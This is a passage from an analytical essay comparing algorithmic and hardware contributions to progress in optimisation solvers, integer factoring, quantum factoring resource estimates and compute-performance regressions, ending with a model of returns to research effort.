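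Bixby continued the series with Gurobi, whose first release in 2009 roughly equalled CPLEX 11.0. By 2015 he had measured a further 38.6-fold speedup, which takes the product above 1.1 million. He said that a 2015 solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a 2015 machine. That figure appears to be calculated from the same product rather than measured by swapping solvers and machines.

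### Old papers, new gains

The tenfold gain of version 6.5 came from already published research. Ralph Gomory published cutting-plane algorithms in 1957, and other researchers added to the theory throughout the 1970s. In 1983 and 1987, two teams modified commercial solvers to show that cuts and simplification could solve real models that had seemed intractable. Yet the solvers on sale still used the branch-and-bound methods of the 1970s, and Bixby thinks their success had led to stagnation. For version 6.5, the CPLEX developers tried to include as many of the unused ideas as they could.

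The next-largest gain, 5.5-fold in version 3.0, has a similar history. It came from the dual simplex method, which Carlton Lemke proposed in 1954. The method works through plans that would be optimal if they didn't break a constraint, and repairs the violations one by one. Solvers had long used it inside branch and bound, where each new branch adds a constraint that the previous answer breaks. It became a strong general method only in the early 1990s, with help from better rules for choosing each step.

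Both gains therefore arrived about 40 years after the first papers they drew on. Version 6.5 brought a tenfold gain in a single release, but no single publication accounts for all of it. A survey that dates progress by publication would also place much of that gain in the wrong decades.

Hardware caused some of the delay. In the 1960s, one early solver ran on an IBM 7094 that had only magnetic tape for storage, so it had to follow each branch to the end before going back, even when the branch looked unpromising. Better search orders became practical on later machines, so an improvement that looks like pure software may have needed a bigger computer.

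A theoretical breakthrough can also bring no practical gain. The simplex method takes exponential time in the worst case, and in 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published the first polynomial-time method for linear programs. The paper brought an enormous gain in worst-case operation count, but programmers quickly gave up on using the method. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method was more useful. It led to barrier methods, which approach the best corner through the interior of the permitted area, and competition from these methods prompted new work on simplex.

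### Separating hardware from software, 2001 to 2020

To measure hardware progress alone, Koch and his co-authors used a part of CPLEX that handles flows through networks, because the versions from 2000 and 2019 took exactly the same number of steps on every test problem. Slides on the same study by Koch, Berthold and colleagues give average times of 1,146 seconds on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and 56 seconds on a modern Core i7, which they put at a 20-fold hardware gain. The gain fell to about half that when other work kept the rest of the modern processor busy.

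To measure software progress, the study ran old and new solvers on the modern machine. It compared the fastest result for each problem from three solvers released between 2000 and 2003 with the fastest from a group released between 2017 and 2020. The new group was about nine times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on integer programs. Combined with the hardware gains, the total speedup was about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for integer programs.

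The new solvers could use eight processor cores, while nearly all the old ones used a single core, so part of the factor of 50 is what Christiano would call adaptation to bigger computers. The experimenters couldn't run his first match, with new software on old hardware, because the new programs don't run on the old 32-bit machines.

The speedups also varied widely around the average. The new solvers on the Core i7 solved one model 57 times faster than the old solvers on the Pentium, and another 43,725 times faster. The number of branches fell only from 467,454 to 192,719 on the first model, but from 28,354 to one on the second.

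Speedups were larger on harder models, as they were in SAT solving. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier test in which CPLEX 8.0 was about 12 times faster than version 5.0 on average, but 528 times faster on models that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Such figures probably overstate the difference between hard and easy models. Reordering a model's constraints can change its running time a great deal, so a list of the old solver's slowest models will include some that were slow by chance.

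The factor of 50 also covers only the 105 of 339 integer programs that both the old and the new solvers solved within a day. In the newest collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 models (156 elsewhere in the study) when given 24 hours for each on the modern machine. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those 149 and finished 123 of them in under ten minutes.

Koch and colleagues report these failures separately because the average speed-up over the whole collection depends heavily on how they are counted. Counting each failure as 24 hours, the time limit, gives an average speed-up of 335 times. With a one-hour limit the average is 37 times, and if each failure counts as 100 times the 24-hour limit, it is 8,125 times.

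The old solvers took between two and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so a twelvefold increase in compute brought few additional solutions. With the old methods, integer programming was close to algorithm-limited. Koch and colleagues also think that hardware and software now work against each other to some extent, because newer methods are designed to reduce the number of branches, while additional cores help mainly when there are many branches to share out. The old solvers solved two of the 339 models without branching, and the new ones solved 25.

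### Grötschel's production-planning model

The best-known figure in this field comes from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. The US President's science advisers used it as an example to support their 2010 claim about algorithms. According to the passage quoted in *Algorithms Rule Performance*, a 2016 post by the user brianpeiris, a production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of 1,000 to this 43-million-fold speedup, and algorithms contributed a factor of 43,000, or 61% of the gain in orders of magnitude.

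The model is almost certainly one that Bixby timed, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. He ran three versions of CPLEX on the same 2-gigahertz Pentium 4. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, which is about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so the famous 82-year figure seems to be an extrapolation. An ordinary computer in 1988 probably couldn't have loaded the model, since even in 1999 a machine with 512 megabytes of memory could handle models only slightly larger.

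The software factor was measured, but on only one model. Bixby's average gain for linear programs over almost the same period was 3,300, so this model improved 13 times as much as the average. Grace judged that the model was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". Course slides from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2009) include a less dramatic case. A planning model with 200,000 variables took more than 40 hours with the 1988 version of CPLEX, 18 minutes with the 1994 version and 12 minutes with the 2004 version. The total gain was just over 200, nearly all of it by 1994. The slides don't specify the hardware.

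The two models also differ in the source of the gain. The planning model sped up when the solver switched from ordinary simplex to dual simplex. For Grötschel's model, Bixby says the algorithm was Dantzig's original simplex method, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better ways of carrying out its steps. A forecaster who had seen only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

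An answer in the forum thread *does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* points out that the advisers had presented the model as "just one example". Later retellings are less accurate. Gurobi's *mathematical optimization past present and future (part 2)* credits linear programming algorithms with a five-million-fold gain between 1988 and 2004, but that figure is Bixby's total, which includes a factor of 1,600 from faster machines.

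### The plateau in linear programming

Bixby's average 3,300-fold speedup compares the 1988 version of CPLEX with the fastest of three methods in 2004 (ordinary simplex, dual simplex and barrier). He found essentially no further improvement in the standard algorithms up to 2012, and little by 2015. Integer programming kept improving during those years, even though its solvers rely on solving linear programs at every branch.

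| Problems | Period | Software | Hardware | Software gain per year | Software's share, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's model | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 | 104% | 61% |
| Linear programs (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 66% | 52% |
| Linear programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 12% | 42% |
| Integer programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 22% | 57% |

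Software's share stays fairly close to half in every row, but the yearly gain from software varies almost ninefold. For linear programs, both software and hardware improved more slowly after the early 2000s. An estimate of r for linear programming therefore depends heavily on whether the data stop in 2004.

The ninefold gain from 2001 to 2020 is consistent with the plateau, because some of it may date from before 2004, and Koch and colleagues found little theoretical progress behind the rest. Solvers got better at simplifying models before solving them and ran barrier methods on more cores. The largest effect was on the size of the problems they could solve. When a linear program with 29 million variables was published in 2008, no solver could solve it. In 2009 CPLEX took 139 days to do so. Modern solvers need 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and two terabytes of memory, which is 200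 times faster, though much of the speedup comes from the machine.

A plateau may also end. In the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work on the simplex method, most specialists thought it could not be improved much further, but the 3,300-fold gain came after that.

### Choosing the algorithm to suit the chip

In 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors. These chips do thousands of similar calculations at once and work best on tables with few zeros. The constraints of a real model form a table that is almost all zeros, and each step of the simplex method depends on the one before.

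*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers now make increasingly effective use of graphics processors for linear programs, and cites 2021 work by David Applegate and colleagues. Their method, PDLP, keeps a trial plan and a trial price for each limited resource and adjusts them in turn, rather than visiting corners. In the workshop, if the plan uses more than 24 hours, PDLP raises the price of an hour. If a desk earns more than its hours and plywood cost at current prices, PDLP adds desks to the plan. It settles at three bookcases and 1.5 desks, with an hour priced at $75 and a sheet of plywood at $50.

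Each adjustment requires little more than multiplying the table of constraints by a list of numbers, which a graphics processor can divide among its many cores. But the method usually takes far more steps than simplex and gives a less exact answer. It would probably have been a poor choice on a single 1990s processor, so its advantage comes largely from suiting new hardware.

Solving linear programs faster may help integer programming less. Branch and bound needs a corner solution to restart quickly, and getting from an approximate solution to a corner takes a simplex calculation that is hard to split among cores. Barrier methods already have this problem. Bixby also estimated in 2012 that hard linear programs were the obstacle in only about 2% of real integer models.

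Solvers continue to improve by other routes. *Last fifty years of integer linear programming* (2025) reports that they now solve in seconds problems that were out of reach a decade earlier. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, a 2026 survey, lists five Chinese solvers launched since 2019 and reports that some already rank among the best on public benchmarks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* puts the combined gain from hardware and software since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. The lower figure matches the average gain Koch and colleagues measured for integer programs, while the upper one exceeds the 43,725-fold gain on the most improved model in their list of examples.

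## Factoring: the record of numbers factored and the cost of each

The evidence on factoring consists of the record numbers factored, the computing time each took, and formulas for the running time of each method. Worst-case formulas were little use for SAT solvers and integer programs, but they come much closer to real running times for factoring, because the numbers people try to factor are products of two large primes, and such products are about equally hard to factor if they have the same length.

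RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a public challenge, and most of the record factorizations since then have been of numbers on that list.

### Finding two equal squares

Trial division is hopeless for such numbers. If n has 100 digits and is the product of two 50-digit primes, a program has to try divisors up to about 10<sup>50</sup>. At a billion divisions a second, that would take about 10<sup>33</sup> years.

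Modern methods look instead for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n. Then n divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). Unless n divides x − y or x + y, each of them shares a factor with n, which Euclid's algorithm finds quickly. According to the introductory article *The Number Field Sieve*, a randomly chosen pair fails less than half the time, so a program needs only a few pairs.

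Take n = 1,649. The first three squares above it leave these remainders:

- 41² − 1,649 = 32 = 2<sup>5</sup>
- 42² − 1,649 = 115 = 5 × 23
- 43² − 1,649 = 200 = 2<sup>3</sup> × 5<sup>2</sup>

None of the remainders is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by n. Since 41 × 43 is 1,763, which is 114 more than n, x is 114 and y is 80. Their difference is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, so 1,649 = 17 × 97.

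The remainder 115 was no help because no other number on the list is divisible by 23. Useful remainders are smooth, meaning that all their prime factors are small. A product of smooth numbers is a square when every prime appears an even number of times. Once a program has more smooth remainders than primes to track, some combination of them must have a square product, and the program can find it with linear algebra. For RSA-240, a 240-digit number, the table of exponents had 282 million rows.

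### What each sieve changed

The first practical method of this kind, from 1975, took its remainders from a continued fraction and tested them one at a time. Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve, from the early 1980s, takes them from consecutive squares, as in the example, which the lecture slides *Combinations of congruences* describe as a simpler source. Testing them also takes much less computation. Since 5 divides the remainders for 42 and 43, it also divides those for 47 and 48, 52 and 53, and so on. A program can therefore step along the list marking every multiple of 5, and do the same for the other small primes. Another set of slides, *Sieve-based factoring*, concludes that the quadratic sieve can handle numbers twice as long as an earlier method by John Dixon can.

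The quadratic sieve's weakness is that its remainders have at least half as many digits as n, and long numbers are rarely smooth. Only 0.13% of the numbers up to a million have no prime factor above 7, compared with about 14% of the numbers up to 1,000. The number field sieve, which John Pollard and others developed from 1988, replaces each long remainder with two much shorter numbers that both have to be smooth. It gets them from a pair of polynomials with a common root modulo n, and works in number systems that contain the polynomials' roots. Each step takes more work, but the method needs far fewer steps when n is large.

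The leading terms of the two running times are

$$C_{\text{QS}}(n) = \exp\left((\ln n \,\ln\ln n)^{1/2}\right)$$

$$C_{\text{NFS}}(n) = \exp\left(1.923\,(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln\ln n)^{2/3}\right)$$

| Digits in n | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 1/3 |
| 250 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 270 |
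| 617 | 10<sup>44</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> | 800 million |

By the standard running-time formulas, the number field sieve is about three times slower than the older quadratic sieve at 100 digits and nearly a billion times faster at 617 digits, the length of a common RSA key. The two methods break even at about 125 digits, so the newer one helps only when there is enough compute to factor numbers longer than that. The quadratic sieve remained the most practical general method until about 1994.

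The table is only illustrative. The full formulas contain an extra term in the exponent that shrinks towards zero as n grows but has no known value at any particular size. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, warn that this term makes the estimate very inaccurate. Ratios between estimates for the same method seem more reliable. Heinrichs and Januszewski (2026), in *cuda-mpqs*, used the quadratic sieve on graphics processors (GPUs) to factor RSA-100 in 51 seconds on one chip. RSA-155 took 701 hours of the same chip's time, or 49,000 times as much. They report that this ratio is within 50% of what the formula predicts without the extra term.

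The formulas also show that better methods moved factoring towards the compute-limited end of the scale. A 10,000-fold increase in compute adds only eight digits with trial division, but it takes the quadratic sieve from 100 digits to about 148 and the number field sieve from 250 to about 357.

### From 20 digits to 270

According to Grace, people in the 1970s could factor hard numbers of about 20 digits. Lehigh University's *Factoring method chronology* describes hard 27-digit numbers as out of reach in 1967, and gives the 69-digit and 100-digit entries below. The dates from 2005 to 2020 come from LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*. A core-year is one processor core running for a year.

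| Date | Number | Digits | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1983 | a factor of a Mersenne number | 69 | a Cray 1 supercomputer |
| 1988–1991 | a hard general number | 100 | workstations linked by e-mail |
| May 2005 | RSA-200 | 200 | |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 | about 1,500 core-years |
| December 2019 | RSA-240 | 240 | 953 core-years |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | about 2,700 core-years |
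| September 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 | about 4,900 GPU-days |
| September 2026 | RSA-896 | 270 | up to 2,048 GPUs |

RSA Security named some numbers after their number of decimal digits and others after their length in bits. The figure for RSA-768 comes from Boudot and colleagues, who say that a later computation, which took 5,300 core-years, needed 3.5 times as many as RSA-768. RSA-240 is harder to factor than RSA-768 but took fewer core-years, partly because the cores used were ten years newer. RSA-250 took 2.8 times as long as RSA-240 on the same reference processor, close to the 2.7 calculated from the leading term.

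The two latest records came within weeks of each other, after six years without one. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 with the number field sieve. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises his account: he adapted an existing open-source program to run on GPUs, with help from AI coding agents, and estimated the cost at $414,000. He used no new algorithm, but thought he had made the sieving stage about ten times cheaper than in the best publicly known work.

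That tenfold saving is in money, so a good deal of it may come from hardware progress. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250, which would be 8,100 core-years. Lu used about 13 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of some 600 of the earlier cores. These totals don't show how much of that gain came from the faster chip and how much from the better program.

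Anthropic engineer Steve Weis then factored RSA-896 with help from the company's AI model Claude, according to Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026). The number of chips isn't enough to calculate the compute he used, which also depends on how long they ran.

Since 2009 the factoring record has grown by about 2.3 digits a year, less than half the 5.5 a year that Grace measured up to 2013. Adding ten digits now roughly triples the computation needed. The RSA Factoring Challenge also stopped offering prizes in 2007, so fewer people may have been trying.

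### How much of the record came from hardware

Grace's 10,000-fold increase in computing power since 1990 is an increase in the processor time used for each record. She measured it in years of a processor of fixed speed, so it reflects faster machines, more machines and longer runs. The challenge set no time limit, and a team that borrowed twice as many computers could factor a longer number without any progress in hardware. The published figures also changed units in 2000, and her conversion was approximate. She wanted to compare the processor time for each record with the time expected for a number of that length, but couldn't find a good enough estimate.

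Heinrichs and Januszewski's measurements allow a rough version of that comparison. They needed 49,000 times as much compute to factor a 155-digit number as a 100-digit one with the quadratic sieve, the 1990 method. With Grace's figure of 10,000 times as much compute, that method would not have reached 150 digits, while the record in 2009 was 232 digits. Even if Grace's figure were a hundred times too low, the quadratic sieve would have reached only about 175 digits.

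So most of those extra digits depended on better methods. But the number field sieve alone would not have raised the record in 1990, because the record was around 100 digits and the new method was no faster at that length. The SAT time-leap experiment gave a similar result, since only a new solver on a new machine could finish many of the formulas. These results don't show how much of the 10,000-fold increase came from faster chips and how much from larger budgets.

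Boudot and colleagues did measure software progress on identical hardware, but for a related problem, computing discrete logarithms. A discrete logarithm is an unknown exponent in arithmetic with remainders. For example, 3<sup>4</sup> is 81, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17, so the discrete logarithm of 13 to base 3 is 4. The number field sieve can also compute discrete logarithms when the divisor is a large prime. For a 795-bit prime, the same length as RSA-240, this took the team 3.3 times as much computing as factoring RSA-240.

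The previous discrete-logarithm record, for a 768-bit prime, had needed about 4,000 core-years for the sieving stage. Boudot and colleagues happened to have the same type of processor, and tests on it showed that their own 795-bit sieving would have taken about 3,100. They estimated that the longer prime made the problem 2.25 times harder. The algorithmic gain was therefore

$$G = \frac{2.25 \times 4{,}000}{3{,}100} \approx 2.9$$

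The two records were a little over three years apart, so this is an improvement of roughly 40% a year. That figure covers only sieving. The factor of 2.25 relies on the same inaccurate formula as before, although its errors matter less when the numbers are so close in size.

They give much of the credit to ideas that specialists had known for years. One was to sieve only one of the two numbers in each pair for smoothness, then test the other numbers in large batches. Another was to tune the calculation carefully by simulating all of it with small samples of data before choosing its settings. CPLEX similarly made a large gain by putting old research on cutting planes to use.

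### Discrete logarithms that suddenly became easy

Progress was very different on another version of the discrete-logarithm problem, which uses fields of small characteristic. These are number systems built from very small primes, such as those with 2<sup>k</sup> elements, where each element is a string of k zeros and ones. From 1984 the best methods for these fields had the same type of running-time formula as the number field sieve, with ln n raised to the power 1/3. Cryptographers had proposed using some of these fields in encryption, so people cared about the problem.

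In February 2013 Antoine Joux published a method that lowered the power from 1/3 to about 1/4. In June, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Thomé announced a quasi-polynomial method, which appeared at a conference in 2014. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of k, but far more slowly than that of the earlier methods. Joux and a rival group led from Dublin took turns setting records. The largest field grew from 2<sup>1,778</sup> elements in February 2013 to 2<sup>6,168</sup> in May, and another team reached 2<sup>9,234</sup> in January 2014.

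The calculation for 2<sup>6,168</sup> took less than 550 processor-hours. Six years later, Boudot and colleagues' calculation took about 50,000 times as much processor time, although their prime was only 795 bits long. The older method for general fields of this kind would have needed about 10<sup>44</sup> operations for 2<sup>6,168</sup>, going by the leading term of its running-time formula, while 550 processor-hours allow around 10<sup>16</sup>.

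That would be a gain of 28 orders of magnitude, more than Christiano's commenter had claimed for a single paper. But this figure overstates what Joux's paper achieved. The leading term is especially unreliable when extrapolated this far, the record fields had a special structure that makes them easier, and improvements in the preceding months had already reduced the computation needed a good deal. Still, a handful of papers in less than two years made a problem that had been hard for decades easy, and cryptographers abandoned these fields. This is probably the best example in mathematics of what the commenter had in mind. The advance has not carried over to factoring or to large prime fields, where the number field sieve is still the best known method.

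A smaller improvement followed in September 2026, in an attack on a basic form of RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that researchers from San Diego and Nancy cut the operations needed from 2<sup>80</sup> to 2<sup>65</sup> for a 1,024-bit key, and from 2<sup>112</sup> to 2<sup>90</sup> for a 2,048-bit key. If the paper passes peer review, it will have reduced the operations by factors of about 33,000 and 4 million. But the attacker first has to send billions of queries to a device that holds the secret key, so the method doesn't factor a number from scratch.

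Rumours in November 2026 that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA were unfounded. The paper behind them did not concern RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that factoring a 2,048-bit number on ordinary computers would take about 10<sup>10</sup> times as much effort as factoring RSA-260.

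### Estimates for quantum computers

In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time factoring method for quantum computers, which calculate with quantum bits, or qubits. Existing quantum computers are far too small to factor a 2,048-bit number this way, so researchers estimate what a large enough machine would need. If two estimates assume the same hardware, the difference between them comes from better methods.

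*Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) traces the estimated number of physical qubits needed from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå's 2019 design needed 20 million qubits running for eight hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. Gidney's 2025 design needed fewer than a million qubits running for about five days, or about 120 million qubit-hours, so most of the twentyfold saving in qubits came from running the computation for longer.

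Several designs from 2026 need far fewer qubits, but they assume different machines:

- *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) needs fewer than 100,000 qubits for a month. With a million, it would take eight hours.
- Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, describe a design that needs about 23,000 qubits for 3.14 days, using a type of qubit that they assume never suffers one of the two main kinds of error.
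- An estimate for neutral atoms needs only around 10,000 qubits, according to Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) leaves such designs out of its chart of progress and compares only estimates with similar hardware assumptions. It notes that Pinnacle connects each qubit to ten others, while a standard flat chip needs only four connections per qubit. It also notes that Pinnacle relies on error-correcting codes that researchers have not yet simulated extensively.

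Counting logical qubits and Toffoli gates avoids most of this problem. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit, which may take hundreds of physical qubits to build. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and is among the steps in the calculation that need the most resources. For each design, the table lists the setting with the smallest product of the two counts, except for 2019, where it lists the published design.

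| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | 6,200 | 2.7 billion | 16.7 trillion |
| Gidney (2025) | 1,691 | 4.71 billion | 8.0 trillion |
| Sharma and Lau (November 2026) | 1,806 | 2.55 billion | 4.6 trillion |
| Li, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) | 2,433 | 0.98 billion | 2.4 trillion |

Gidney's 2025 paper roughly halved the product. The two papers from November 2026 each improved on his design, one by a factor of 1.7 and the other by 3.3. The total gain over seven years is about sevenfold, or 32% a year, with no change in machines.

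Gidney saved qubits by replacing arithmetic on very long numbers with separate calculations for about 21,000 small primes, an approach taken from earlier work by three French researchers. Each calculation looks up values in its own table. Sharma and Lau noticed that all the lookups use the same address, so one lookup can return the values for several primes with almost no extra Toffoli gates. With this and two smaller changes, their design needed 61% fewer gates than Gidney's published setting. But it also used more qubits, and Gidney's design could have used extra qubits to reduce its gate count too. Their design needed 46% fewer gates than the best version of Gidney's that uses no more qubits than theirs.

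They also found that the best design depends on the machine. Sharing a lookup among many primes speeds up the calculation on a standard type of error-corrected chip but slows it on one of the neutral-atom designs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same idea independently and shared each lookup among up to 24 primes. They used large language models to search for ways to redesign the whole calculation, and a separate program to check the resulting circuits. Their paper, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, gives the lowest estimate so far, 0.93 billion Toffoli gates with 2,919 logical qubits, or 0.95 billion when they count every gate in the additions.

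## Statistical estimates of what computing power and research effort contribute

In most fields nobody can run old programs on new machines, so researchers rely on records of performance, computing power and research effort. Regressions, which fit a line through these records, can attribute a much larger share of progress to computing power than swap experiments do.

### Performance and computing power in five fields

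*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Neil Thompson also co-wrote the survey of 113 problem families. The chess data run from a 1957 program to the 2019 world computer championship. The weather data compare the US government's temperature forecasts with the temperatures that followed. Protein-folding predictions are scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the predicted shape matches the real one. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding but could work out the computing power for only five entries. For oil, they used the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells, after dropping three other companies whose data were too sparse or looked unreliable.

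In each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. The last column comes from a second test, which uses only the changes between consecutive observations.

| Field | Observations | Effect of ten times the compute | R² | R², changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
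| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 37% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 18 | error 0.30°F smaller | 73% | 3% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 18% |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. The figure for oil leaves out the underlying trend, because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites. They also note that steady gains in performance required exponential growth in compute, so they expect progress to slow as that growth becomes more expensive.

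### When compute and methods rise together

Grace's survey found, by contrast, that overall gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total. Her estimates for Go and chess were noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. Hardware also accounted for about half in the physics simulations she looked at, though their authors had picked them to show off improvements in software.

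The two results can both hold, because a regression on compute alone can attribute to compute gains that came from better methods. Suppose a game-playing program gains 100 points whenever its compute grows tenfold, and another 100 whenever better methods make it ten times as efficient. If both happen once a decade, the regression would attribute all 200 points to the tenfold growth in compute.

| Year | Compute | Efficiency of methods | Rating |
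|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 1,400 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

A regression of rating on compute gives 200 points for each tenfold increase and an R² of 1, although compute produced only half of the gain. The first program would get a rating of 1,300 on the last machine, not the 1,600 that the regression predicts. By Grace's measure, the gains from algorithms here are as large as those from hardware. If methods had become only about three times as efficient each decade, the gains from algorithms would be half as large as those from hardware, and the regression would still have an R² of 1.

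Adding a measure of methods to the regression would not help, because any division of the 200 points would fit the data equally well. The problem remains when two quantities rise nearly in step. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb that if two explanatory variables have a correlation of ρ, n observations separate their effects only about as well as n(1 − ρ²) observations of uncorrelated variables would. In US data for 1948 to 2014, productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three.

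A new method can also lead people to use more compute. In 2008 the programmers of MoGo, a Go program, adopted a new search technique that scales well and ran it on supercomputers, hoping to beat a professional. A regression on compute alone then counts part of the gain from the new technique as a gain from compute.

Thompson and colleagues partly allow for this, because the share they attribute to computing power implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is close to what Christiano called adaptation to bigger computers. Grace instead tried to subtract the contribution of hardware alone. For chess, Thompson and colleagues also measured computing power in positions examined per second, so rewriting an engine to run twice as fast doubles its measured computing power, even on the same machine.

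They argue that compute does cause better performance, because engineers in these fields test this directly. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that more compute helps, but not that it accounts for 94% of the improvement since the 1970s.

Looking only at changes is a standard way to check whether two trends rise together by coincidence. In chess, this lowers R² from 88% to 3% and the estimated gain from ten times the compute from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is harsh because it requires compute to help immediately, while programmers may need years to exploit a new machine. Successive chess programs also come from different teams, which adds noise. The 95% figure for protein folding is based on four changes.

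Independent evidence from chess supports the estimate by Thompson and colleagues that ten times the compute adds 242 points, or 73 points per doubling. Stockfish gained the same amount per doubling in its developers' one-minute games, and Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle in the 1970s imply about 77. At the estimated rate, the 38% annual growth in compute would add about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year. The estimate may therefore be roughly right, even though some of the growth in positions per second came from programmers. The match could also be luck, since Hippke's tests of one engine gave anything from 24 to 225 points per doubling.

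*Revisiting algorithmic progress* jointly estimates the contributions of compute, algorithms and larger datasets to progress across about a hundred image-recognition models. It uses Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Compute and algorithms each receive about 45% of the credit, and larger datasets about 10%. This method splits joint gains by convention, so the 69 formulas in the SAT experiment that needed both a new solver and a new machine would count half toward each.

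### A model of research

Compute and methods are not independent of a third input, the effort that people put into research. Economists often describe its effect with a model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Let A be the efficiency of a piece of software, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for a fixed result, and let E be the research effort at a given time. The model is

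$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvement becomes as the software gets better.

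The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. To see why the ratio matters, suppose effort stays constant. The solution is then

$$A(t)^{\beta} = A(0)^{\beta} + \beta\theta E^{\lambda} t$$

After a long time the starting value A(0) hardly matters, and A is proportional to E<sup>λ/β</sup>, or E<sup>r</sup>. A team that puts in ten times the effort ends up with software 10<sup>r</sup> times as efficient, which is ten times if r is 1 and about three times if r is 0.5.

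When A and E both grow at steady exponential rates, r can also be estimated quickly by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of E. AI forecasters pay particular attention to whether r exceeds 1, because progress could then speed up on its own if AI systems did all the research.

### Stockfish, the case with the most data

Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, who wrote the paper, had detailed data for only one program, Stockfish. They converted its published Elo gains into a measure of efficiency, using 255 data points. They measured research effort by how many tests of proposed changes volunteers' computers completed each day.

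Their estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so ten times the testing would make Stockfish about 6.8 times as efficient in the long run. The full gain would take a long time to arrive. The estimated λ is 0.39, which means a tenfold increase in testing would at first raise the pace of progress only about 2.5 times. If efficiency were initially growing at Stockfish's average rate of 55% a year, the extra testing would make it four to five times as high after ten years as it would otherwise have been. The estimated β is 0.48, so each doubling of efficiency slows later progress by about 28% at the same level of testing.

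The quick method divides the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in testing, which gives 2.4, nearly three times the better estimate. This ratio attributes all progress to growth in effort, but in the model software keeps improving even when effort is constant. A project with constant effort and any progress at all would therefore appear to have infinite returns.

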